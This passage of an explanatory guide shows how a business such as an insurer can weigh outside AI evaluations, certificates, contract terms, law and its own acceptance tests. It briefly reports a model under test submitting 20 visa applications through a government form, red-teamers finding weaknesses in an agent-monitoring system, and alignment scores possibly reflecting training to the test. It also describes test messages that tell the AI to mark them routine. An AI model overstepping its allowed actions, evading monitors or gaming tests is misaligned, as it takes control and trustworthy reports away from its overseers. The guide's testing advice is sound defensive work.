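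Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks have no power to remove those supervisors.

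Gyges is right about authority, but METR's record partly answers the concern about independence. METR publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would have left out the second point. Still, outsiders cannot see how many criticisms METR softened or dropped.

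Brundage and colleagues propose relying less on auditors' good character. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also propose a nonprofit standards body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The government would approve the body's standards, and auditors could lose their accreditation. This would give customers a reason, which they now lack, to trust an evaluator they have never heard of.

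### Whether the science is ready

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone could yet write good standards for a standards body to enforce on the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra took part in METR's Hugging Face investigation but is writing in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

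Cotra therefore wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions without trusting the evaluator's judgement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead has evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. Apollo's approach probably suits customers better, because a provider that expects someone to check a claim has a reason to state it precisely. Cotra's is better at finding problems the provider never made a claim about, such as the message board.

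The Hugging Face report does well by Cotra's standard because it explains its methods and quotes the agents' reasoning. METR's November assessment does badly, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions. The redactions also prevent other researchers from repeating the analysis, since they cannot do so without the data.

### Few evaluators and fast-moving models

Few people can do this work, and METR appears on both companies' lists. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found a number of new weaknesses. Finding them took two people only three weeks, which suggests that many more remain. Evaluators understandably concentrate on catastrophic risks, so they are unlikely to examine routine uses such as sorting an insurer's mail.

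Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, as the provider changes the model or the software around it, or as people use it differently. They suggest that each finding should state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change. They also suggest automated monitoring between the deeper reviews.

Current practice is far from this. METR's November review covered models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days earlier. On 26 June, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve days later, OpenAI began the experiments that led to the break-in, using GPT-5.6 Sol and several other models. The evaluation did not cover the unreleased prototype that ran alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

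### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 attest

A business is more likely to receive a certificate from its vendor than a report from METR. The two certificates it will see most often cover narrower questions than METR's reports, but they are based on more settled methods.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard issued in 2023, covers AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. To certify a company, an auditor checks that it assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns people to manage them, and reviews and corrects its own practice. The standard does not set a pass mark for any model, so a company could follow it and still sell a system that misses one urgent message in ten, provided it had assessed and accepted that risk.

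SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, so it gives considerably stronger assurance.

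These documents help most with claims about a company's internal practices, such as who can read customers' data or who must approve a software change. The insurer could not check those claims itself. But the documents provide almost no evidence about the model's judgement. A SOC 2 auditor might find nothing wrong with the vendor's 300-word limit on messages if the vendor documented, tested and approved it as its procedures require.

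The scope needs careful reading too. An ISO certificate may cover only part of a company, and its "statement of applicability" lists the controls the company adopted and those it left out. A SOC 2 report may exclude the vendor's suppliers, including the provider that runs the model. The report usually also lists controls the customer must operate for the vendor's controls to work.

### How to use an outside report

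The insurer can go through any outside report or certificate in an hour or two.

1. Match the version. Write down which model, safeguards and dates the evaluator covered, and ask the vendor whether the insurer's system uses the same ones. If the vendor can't say, treat the report as background.
2. Put the evaluator's question into one sentence and compare it with the decision at hand. METR's November assessment asked how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That matters a great deal to governments, but it won't help the insurer choose a system for sorting messages.
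3. Read the exclusions and the redaction statement before the conclusions. Note who set the scope, who could remove material, and whether the evaluator thinks the missing material matters. In a SOC 2 report, look for excluded suppliers and for any control that failed its test.
4. Check who paid, what else the evaluator received from the provider, and whether it could publish without permission.
5. List what remains to be tested. For the insurer, even after an excellent report on the model, the list includes how many urgent messages the whole system misses, how often it declines to handle a message about an assault or an overdose, and what happens to long messages and transcribed phone calls.

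## What to obtain by contract and by law

The insurer has to run the remaining tests itself, but its contract could forbid them. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly signed such a contract, despite having experts on AI governance and a standing AI committee. A fast-growing startup that wanted a well-known customer had offered the school a licence for a new generative AI platform, and the school wanted to look up to date. The licence barred the school from any "test or review" of the system.

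The school negotiated the restriction away at the last minute. Ho and colleagues suggest that the school may have had more leverage than it expected, or that the clause may have been the startup's standard text. The researchers advise buyers to refuse such clauses, to insist on terms that expressly allow experiments and outside evaluation, and to treat the vendor's test sets and error analyses as part of the product.

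A business that cannot test an AI system has to rely on its impressions, which can mislead. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial, run with Colorado's labor department, of an AI assistant for staff who handle benefit claims. The staff liked the assistant, and the results looked better than the department's past record. But compared with a control group, the assistant did not save the time the researchers had expected.

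### Seven things to ask for

| What to obtain | What the insurer should ask for | What it makes possible later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version identity | The exact model release behind each label, and the vendor's current instructions, filters and length limits | Matching a safety claim or an outside report to the system in use |
| Notice of changes | Written notice before the provider or the vendor changes anything, with time to test | Retesting before the change affects customers |
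| Permission to test and to publish results | The right to use its own cases, including deliberately awkward ones, to hire an outsider, and to share what it finds | Testing before purchase and after changes, and comparing results with other customers |
| Logs | Each message as the model received it, with the label, the version and the time | Finding the cause of a mistake and counting the other messages it affected |
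| Incident notices | Notice, within a fixed number of days, of any failure at the vendor or the provider that could affect the insurer | Deciding whether to restrict or stop the system before it harms someone |
| Retirement dates | The date on which the provider will withdraw the model, several months ahead | Choosing and testing a replacement without a rush |
| Data and configuration on exit | Past messages, labels, staff corrections and instructions, in a format another supplier can use | Switching without starting again |

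The contract should usually specify a pinned version of the model, meaning a fixed, dated release rather than a name that points to whatever release is current. It should also cover the rest of the system, because the vendor could change its definition of "urgent" without changing the model.

It also matters whether the contract requires logs of what the customer wrote or of what the model received. If the vendor logs each message as the customer wrote it, the insurer will see the sentence about water coming through the ceiling and conclude that the model misread it. A log of what the model received would show that the vendor's software had cut the sentence off.

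Permission to publish can matter even to a company that has no plans to write a paper. Without it, the insurer might not be able to show its list of missed messages to another insurer or to an outside evaluator. Software sellers have restricted such sharing for decades, using terms known in the industry as DeWitt clauses. They are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose unflattering database tests in the early 1980s led Oracle to stop customers from publishing benchmarks.

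The insurer should settle who owns the configuration before it signs. Its own claims staff may have spent weeks helping to define an urgent message, yet the vendor may regard the finished instructions as its own property. (Financial regulators already expect firms to plan their exit from important suppliers.)

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms

Large providers' standard terms seem to restrict testing less than the law school's draft licence does. *Provision record*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, quotes the restrictions in Anthropic's commercial terms. Customers may not use Anthropic's service to build a competing product or train competing models, and may not reverse engineer it, but the clause does not mention testing. The list of restrictions in OpenAI's older *Business Terms*, which OpenAI has since replaced, did not ban testing either.

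Both companies have made checking outputs the customer's job. OpenAI's older terms made customers solely responsible for judging whether an answer was accurate and suitable for their purpose, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, which cover schools, also make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs.

The insurer still needs written permission to test the model with hostile messages, which can get an account suspended. It also needs permission to use the model's labels to train a small sorting program, which it might want as a backup. OpenAI's older terms explicitly allowed customers to train classifiers for their own use. Anthropic bans training "competing" models, and it is less clear whether that ban covers a private sorting program.

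Terms on notice of changes are weaker. OpenAI promises to email business customers if an update materially reduces the service's functionality, and they then have five business days to choose to terminate. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* suggests that this clause was still there in August 2026. An update could improve the model for most customers while making it slightly worse at recognising burst pipes, and OpenAI might reasonably see no reduction in functionality. Five business days is also very little time to test a change and find a replacement. The insurer has no contract with OpenAI, so the email would go to the vendor. The insurer needs a clause in its own contract requiring the vendor to forward such notices, preferably the same day.

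Anthropic tells customers that it will email them when it updates its commercial terms, usage policy and several related documents. This is useful, but customers should not assume that these emails also cover changes in how the model behaves.

OpenAI's *Service Terms*, a separate web page, can also undo negotiated promises, because they override the customer's agreement wherever the two conflict. ConductAtlas' series of change records, which includes *Change record* (2026), shows that the page changed on 2 June, 13 June and 11 September 2026. A vendor that negotiates a longer notice period should therefore add that the negotiated clause takes priority over the page, and someone should check the page about once a month.

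### What the law provides in December 2026

The law gives some businesses part of this list without negotiation. Much of that law is not yet in force, and much of the rest protects parties other than the deploying business.

| Rule | Who benefits | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model | The vendor | In force since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
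| EU: telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | The public | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU: machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | The public | In force since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| EU: instructions for deployers of high-risk systems, and deployers' own duties | The deploying business and the people its decisions affect | Deferred to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
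| California: SB 53 | The public and state authorities | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| US: federal purchasing memoranda | Federal agencies | Issued in April 2025, and open to withdrawal by any administration |

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build systems on it, such as the insurer's vendor, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do. The documentation includes the tasks the provider intended, the longest input the model accepts and the kinds of data used in training, though the provider can still protect its trade secrets. The insurer isn't entitled to this documentation under Article 53 because it only uses the finished system, so its contract should require the vendor to pass on a copy.

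The act provides much more for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the supplier must give the deploying business instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks, the changes already planned, and how to collect and read its logs. Article 26 gives the deploying business duties of its own:

- It must follow the instructions and put competent, trained people in charge of oversight.
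- It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- If it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities.
- If it identifies a serious incident, it must report it immediately, first to the supplier.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter, which contain the duties of both suppliers and deploying businesses.

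If the insurer operates in the EU, it probably still won't benefit from the act in December 2027. Cooley includes insurance among the high-risk fields, but the only insurance uses on the act's list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The list also covers systems that classify emergency calls. A message to an insurer about a burst pipe is probably not an emergency call, but a lawyer should check. The insurer can still copy the parts of Articles 13 and 26 that it wants into its contract.

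California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model, describing its intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Customers won't see these incident reports, which are exempt from public records requests, but the state office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

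SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the prohibition would not cover a misleading claim about sorting customer messages. Only the state's attorney general can collect the penalties.

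In October, the White House also told AI companies that they must disclose and remedy security incidents, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department form. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the White House statement gave no penalties for failing to do so, so the insurer should not count on hearing about incidents this way.

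Federal agencies have the strongest rights as customers. Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget set the rules, M-25-21 for using AI and M-25-22 for buying it. An agency must test a high-impact system in realistic conditions before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. Its contracts must allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation, and cannot prevent it from sharing the vendor's test results internally. Ho and colleagues note that the law school's clause would have conflicted with these rules if a federal agency had been buying a system that affected people's rights.

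Agencies do not always use the rights they have. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI in 2024 that affected people's rights, but its evaluation plan for 2025 did not mention AI. A business could easily make the same mistake by negotiating permission to test and then giving nobody time to do it.

### When a safety statement becomes a legal claim

Regulators have begun to treat AI companies' safety claims like other advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News confirmed with the agency in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

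Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each FTC demand runs more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. With these documents, the agency can compare what a company knew with what it told customers. It also plans to make senior executives testify. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry extends to METR, an outside evaluator, whose files may also become evidence.

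The FTC can act against deceptive claims about AI without a special AI law. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, explains that a statement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, and that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Words such as "isolated" and "monitored" may be harmless description in one setting but a testable promise in a sales presentation. So when a vendor writes that it monitors every answer, the insurer can fairly ask what evidence the vendor had at the time.

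The inquiry has produced no public finding of wrongdoing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* describes an earlier inquiry, from 2023, in which the agency demanded OpenAI's public statements about accuracy and risk, and details of how it marketed its products to businesses.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts on the day the FTC sent its latest demands. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and not adequately disclosing known risks. They say the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product.

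OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It added that no system can be perfect and that it would keep working with experts and the states, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations, but such suits can be expensive. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

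The legal pressure could lead providers to make vaguer claims, since "designed with safety in mind" is much harder to disprove than a failure rate. A business should therefore get the specific claims it relies on written into the contract. Many commercial contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which earlier statements generally don't count, possibly including the system card and everything the salesperson said.

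### Why the right to sue is not enough

The prospect of recovering losses later is a weak reason to skip careful checking, because contracts may cap liability at a small sum. OpenAI's older terms capped each side's liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose a similar cap applied today and the vendor paid the provider a fifth of a cent to sort each message. At 2,000 messages a day, the cap would be about $1,460, which might not cover repairing one ruined ceiling. The vendor's contract with the insurer may well cap liability too.

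The insurer would also need the version, the logs and a dated copy of the claim to prove what went wrong. A business that didn't secure these in the contract may be unable to use its right to sue. Legal action is also slow. The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer and was still asking for documents in October. Any penalties the states win won't go to an insurer that trusted the wrong statement. No matter who built the model, the insurer is still responsible to the driver who waited all night by the road.

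The threat of a lawsuit makes providers more careful, but mainly about harms that somebody notices and traces back to the product. An urgent message that sits in the routine queue until the next morning may never lead to a complaint.

### Customers too small to negotiate

Most of this advice assumes that the supplier will negotiate, and a large provider has little reason to rewrite its contract for an insurer that brings in $1,460 a year. The law school was an unusually attractive customer, and even the insurer's vendor may have to accept the provider's standard terms. This is a serious limitation, but mainly in dealing with the provider. The vendor is probably much smaller and keener to keep the account, and it controls the instructions, the filters, the logs and the length limit.

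The insurer can get some of the items on the list without negotiating. It can keep its own record of every message it sends and every label it receives, and it can run a test during a free trial before signing. It can also compare several vendors' standard terms and choose one that already offers pinned versions, published retirement dates and an export function. A slightly less accurate system with those terms may well be the better purchase, because the insurer will be able to tell when the system gets worse.

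The insurer can also buy the model through a large cloud company, where it or its vendor may already have a contract that covers logging, security and support. The cloud company may also offer several providers' models, which makes switching easier. But the provider's terms often still apply. When US agencies buy Claude through the reseller Carahsoft, for example, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are an agreement between Anthropic and the agency. The provider's notices may also have to go through the reseller, so the insurer should ask whether the reseller passes them on and how quickly.

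Small businesses can also buy together. Ten small insurers that approach a vendor through their trade association are a much more valuable customer than one, and they can share the cost of a lawyer and a set of test messages. They should get legal advice on competition law first and not discuss their own prices. Even without a joint purchase, the association could publish a template contract. Buyers could start with a vendor that already sells to federal agencies, since it has probably agreed to independent testing for them and will find it hard to justify refusing other customers the same clause.

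If the insurer can get only one change to the contract, it should have any ban on testing removed, as the law school did. If there is no such ban, it should probably ask for advance notice from the vendor, because it can run its own tests but cannot easily tell when to repeat them.

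## How to test a system on your own cases

An acceptance test is a test that a business runs on its own cases and that a system must pass before the business relies on it. Once the contract permits testing, a business will usually learn more about common errors from a few hundred of its own cases than from a system card, because the card's results are based on cases from elsewhere. Some of the best evidence for this comes from American hospitals, which have spent years comparing one vendor's accuracy figures with their own records.

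### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, built a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

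In a 2021 study, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The model sent no alert for 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to two choices Epic made. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic's figure did not measure how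 well the model finds patients whom doctors have missed, which is why a hospital buys it.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. This time Epic's figures held up, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

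A hospital would still have needed its own test. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to send an alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could have received far too many alerts or missed most of its sepsis patients. Staff also had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. The accuracy figure also depended on what counted as one case. When Wong and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, instead of judging each visit as a whole, the range fell to between 0.75 and 0.86.

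The first sepsis model was not the only Epic tool to perform worse than Epic reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent studies of five Epic prediction tools. For three of the five, the range Epic reported was entirely above the range found in the independent studies. For example, Epic reported a score of 0.89 for its end-of-life care index, but hospitals measured 0.76. Its general deterioration index did about as well as Epic had said. Results also varied so much between hospitals that the average was a poor guide to any one of them. Within a single network of nine hospitals, the original sepsis model's scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

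These are conventional statistical models, but a language model's advertised accuracy can mislead a customer for the same reasons, since the provider may have tested it on different cases and defined success differently. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a new model silently at first, with nobody acting on its predictions until staff have compared them with what happened. The insurer could do this for two or three weeks. Its clerks would sort messages by hand as before, while the system saved its labels to a file.

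### Seven steps

A silent run shows how the system performs over an ordinary fortnight. An acceptance test also covers the harder cases, and the insurer can reuse it.

1. Name the harms that matter. Besides urgent messages marked routine, the insurer should count urgent messages that the model declines to process, and routine messages marked urgent. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of the 1,900 routine messages, clerks would face 95 false alarms a day on top of the 100 real emergencies.
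2. Collect real cases with known answers. The obvious source is the pile of past messages marked urgent, but that pile leaves out every urgent message that somebody missed. It is better to start from emergency repairs, roadside rescues and complaints about delay, and trace each one back to the customer's first message. Two experienced claims handlers should then label every message separately, without seeing the system's answer. At a minute each, 600 urgent and 1,000 routine messages would take each of them about 27 hours.
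3. Add rare and hostile cases, and score them separately. These might include transcribed phone calls, messages in other languages, an emergency at the end of a long complaint, and a message that tells the AI to mark it as routine. Staff can write such cases if they don't have enough real ones. Mixing them with the ordinary cases would spoil the estimate of the everyday miss rate, because the test contains far more of them than the inbox does.
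4. Keep the set private. A vendor that has the cases and the answers can tune its instructions until the system passes, without making it any better at new messages. The insurer can give the vendor half the cases to help it fix problems, and hold back the other half for the decision. It should also remove customers' names early.
5. Fix the pass marks before looking at any results, and write down who agreed to them.
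6. Run the whole system, not the bare model.
7. Have people check a sample of the grading, even if the grading seems trivial. A spreadsheet error that swaps two columns can fail a good system or pass a bad one.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, suggests two ways to set pass marks. Some failures are unacceptable however good the average is, so after even one, the vendor must fix the system and the business must test it again. For the insurer, missing a message that mentions a trapped or injured person might be one of these failures. For everything else, comparing the system with staff often works better than setting an absolute standard. The insurer can give the same messages to a few of its clerks and count how many urgent ones they miss. If clerks miss 3%, a system that misses 1% is an improvement, and rejecting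 it because it isn't perfect would leave customers worse off.

### Testing the system instead of the model

Public leaderboards rank models by their scores on standard tests, which can help a business draw up a shortlist. *Stop chasing AI benchmarks* (Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the best-known tests cover subjects such as graduate-level science and school mathematics, which have little to do with most office work. It cites Salesforce, which built its own benchmark around tasks its customers need, such as summarising service cases.

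Singapore AISI recommends that testers reach the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations. For the insurer, this means sending test messages through the same route as customers' emails. If staff pasted them into a chat window instead, the test would bypass the vendor's 300-word limit and make the system look better than it is.

When the system fails a case, the insurer should find out which part failed. It can ask the vendor to send the same full message directly to the model. If the model gives the right label, the fault is probably in the vendor's software, and paying for a better model won't help. Candelon and colleagues describe a company that checked its human resources chatbot with both human reviewers and automated tests. The reviewers found that many of the wrong answers came from faulty updates to the company's own data, which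 a test of the model alone could not have revealed.

Breaking the results down by type of message also helps. A system that misses 1% of urgent messages overall might miss none about cars but 8% about water damage. The insurer would want to know that before winter, when pipes can freeze and burst.

### What the numbers can support

If a system fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n unrelated cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is about 5%. So if a test of 300 cases produces no failures, either the true failure rate is below about 1% or the tester got a lucky result that happens at most about one time in 20.

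By the same reasoning, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n cases with no failures is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Thus 300 cases without a failure support a claim of "under 1%", and 3,000 support "under 0.1%".

If the test finds any failures, the insurer needs a 95% interval, roughly the range of true failure rates that fit the result. Any statistics package will calculate one.

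| Urgent messages missed in the test | Estimated miss rate | 95% range | What it could mean in a week of 700 urgent messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 300 | 0% | Up to about 1% | Up to 7 missed |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0% | Up to about 0.1% | Fewer than 1 missed |
| 6 of 600 | 1% | About 0.4% to 2.2% | About 3 to 15 missed |
| 24 of 2,400 | 1% | About 0.6% to 1.5% | About 4 to 10 missed |

The number of urgent messages matters here, not the size of the whole test. If a vendor reports a test on 10,000 messages drawn at random from the insurer's inbox, only about 500 of them would be urgent.

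The pass mark and the size of the test have to be chosen together. Suppose the insurer decides that the upper end of the interval must be below 2%. With 600 urgent messages, a system passes with five misses and fails with six. The insurer should settle the labels and the pass mark before the test, because otherwise somebody will be tempted to relabel the sixth missed message as not urgent. Even a system whose true miss rate is 1% would pass this test only about 45% of the time. With 2,400 urgent messages, the same standard allows 34 misses, and the same system would pass about 98% of the time. A business that can't collect that many cases has to choose between sometimes rejecting a good system and accepting a looser standard.

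The arithmetic is valid only if the cases resemble live traffic and are independent of one another. Three hundred messages from one stormy night would mostly be about roofs, so a clean result would be little evidence of how well the system handles messages about cars.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a different label on another run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests. A single run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for only 92.5% of the prompts, and three runs raised this to 95%. The insurer could run each message three times and look closely at any whose label changes. But it can't count 200 messages run three times as 600 cases, because repeating one message about a burst pipe doesn't test how the system handles the next customer's message.

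### Claims about one in a million

The insurer would need about three million urgent messages with no misses, by the rule of three, to support a claim that a system misses fewer than one in a million. It gets 36,500 urgent messages a year, so the test would take about 82 years, and the provider would withdraw the model long before the test ended.

Tests can miss faults that are far more common than one in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) observes that a model in use often handles orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried, so new failures can appear simply because there are more queries. A test of 600 urgent messages has an 89% chance of missing a fault that affects one in 5,000, but in live use that fault would occur about seven times a year.

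Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that safety tests are informative about common harms but nearly useless for very rare ones, and gives a formula for locating the boundary. Suppose a provider says it has halved a harm that used to occur in 1% of cases, and a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that nothing has changed. If the harm then appears in none of 520 test cases, that chance falls to about 7% under the formula. If the harm used to occur in 0.1% of cases, the same result lowers the chance only to about 44%. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests with this boundary and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

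Targeted tests can be more informative than a larger number of ordinary cases. According to Kaur, a test's value depends on how differently a safe system and an unsafe one would respond to it. In one hypothetical example, an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 clean cases aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. The insurer can ask what would make its system miss an emergency, such as a length limit, and write ten messages to find out. Such tests are very good at finding a particular fault, but they don't show how often the system fails overall.

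The same arithmetic applies to a vendor's "0%". If it means no failures in 20 cases, the true rate could be as high as 14%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined near-zero results in AI developers' reports and warns that a 0% given without the number of cases or attempts can't even establish that there were no failures, since it may be rounded. Developers also count different things. One result counted repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted whole tasks, each with up to 30 attempts.

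The insurer should therefore record that it takes any claim about very rare failures on trust. It can still limit the damage from such failures, for example by having a clerk skim the routine queue every afternoon.

### Grading by another AI model

The insurer's current system is simple to grade because each label is either right or wrong. If the vendor offered a version that writes replies to customers, somebody would have to judge whether each reply gave correct advice, and reading thousands of them is slow. Many developers now give this job to another language model, called an LLM judge.

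The usual check on a judge is how often it agrees with people. This can mislead in the same way as overall accuracy, because a judge that approves everything will score well if most replies are good. It is better to measure separately the share of good replies the judge passes (its sensitivity) and the share of bad replies it fails (its specificity).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use these two figures to correct a score:

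true share of good replies = (share the judge passed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge might pass 90% of good replies and fail 70% of bad ones. If 95% of the replies are actually good, it will pass 87% of all replies, and the system will look worse than it is. If only half are good, it will pass 60%, and the system will look better than it is. Putting 87% into the formula gives (0.87 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), which is 95%, the true share of good replies.

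People have to grade a sample themselves to find the two figures. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 human-graded answers to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide, however many answers the judge graded. The sample also needs plenty of bad replies. A random 200 might contain only ten, which is too few to show how well the judge spots them. Even then, an interval that wide can't confirm that fewer than 1% of replies are dangerous.

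For rare failures, the insurer can instead use the judge to screen replies first. People would then check every reply the judge fails and a random sample of those it passes. If they find nothing wrong in a sample of 300 passed replies, the insurer can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all passed replies are bad.

A business should measure the judge again whenever it changes the model that writes the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge mark biology answers from two models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and only 0.18 on the other's. When judges differ this much, a correction measured on one model and applied to both can confidently pick the wrong winner, as happened in Fiedler's study. (Comparing two versions of a system is a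 matter for the next section.)

### When judge and judged come from the same provider

A judge may also favour answers written by its own family of models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. Each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three, and differences in quality did not explain this. The judges also changed their verdict 55% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

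Clear criteria don't remove a model's bias toward its own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used pass-or-fail criteria that a computer could check. On tests of computer code, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass it by mistake if GPT-5 had written it. A customer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this. With medical conversations, the bias moved scores by up to ten points, and criteria about referring people to emergency care were among the most affected. An insurer that grades replies about accidents should probably watch for the same bias.

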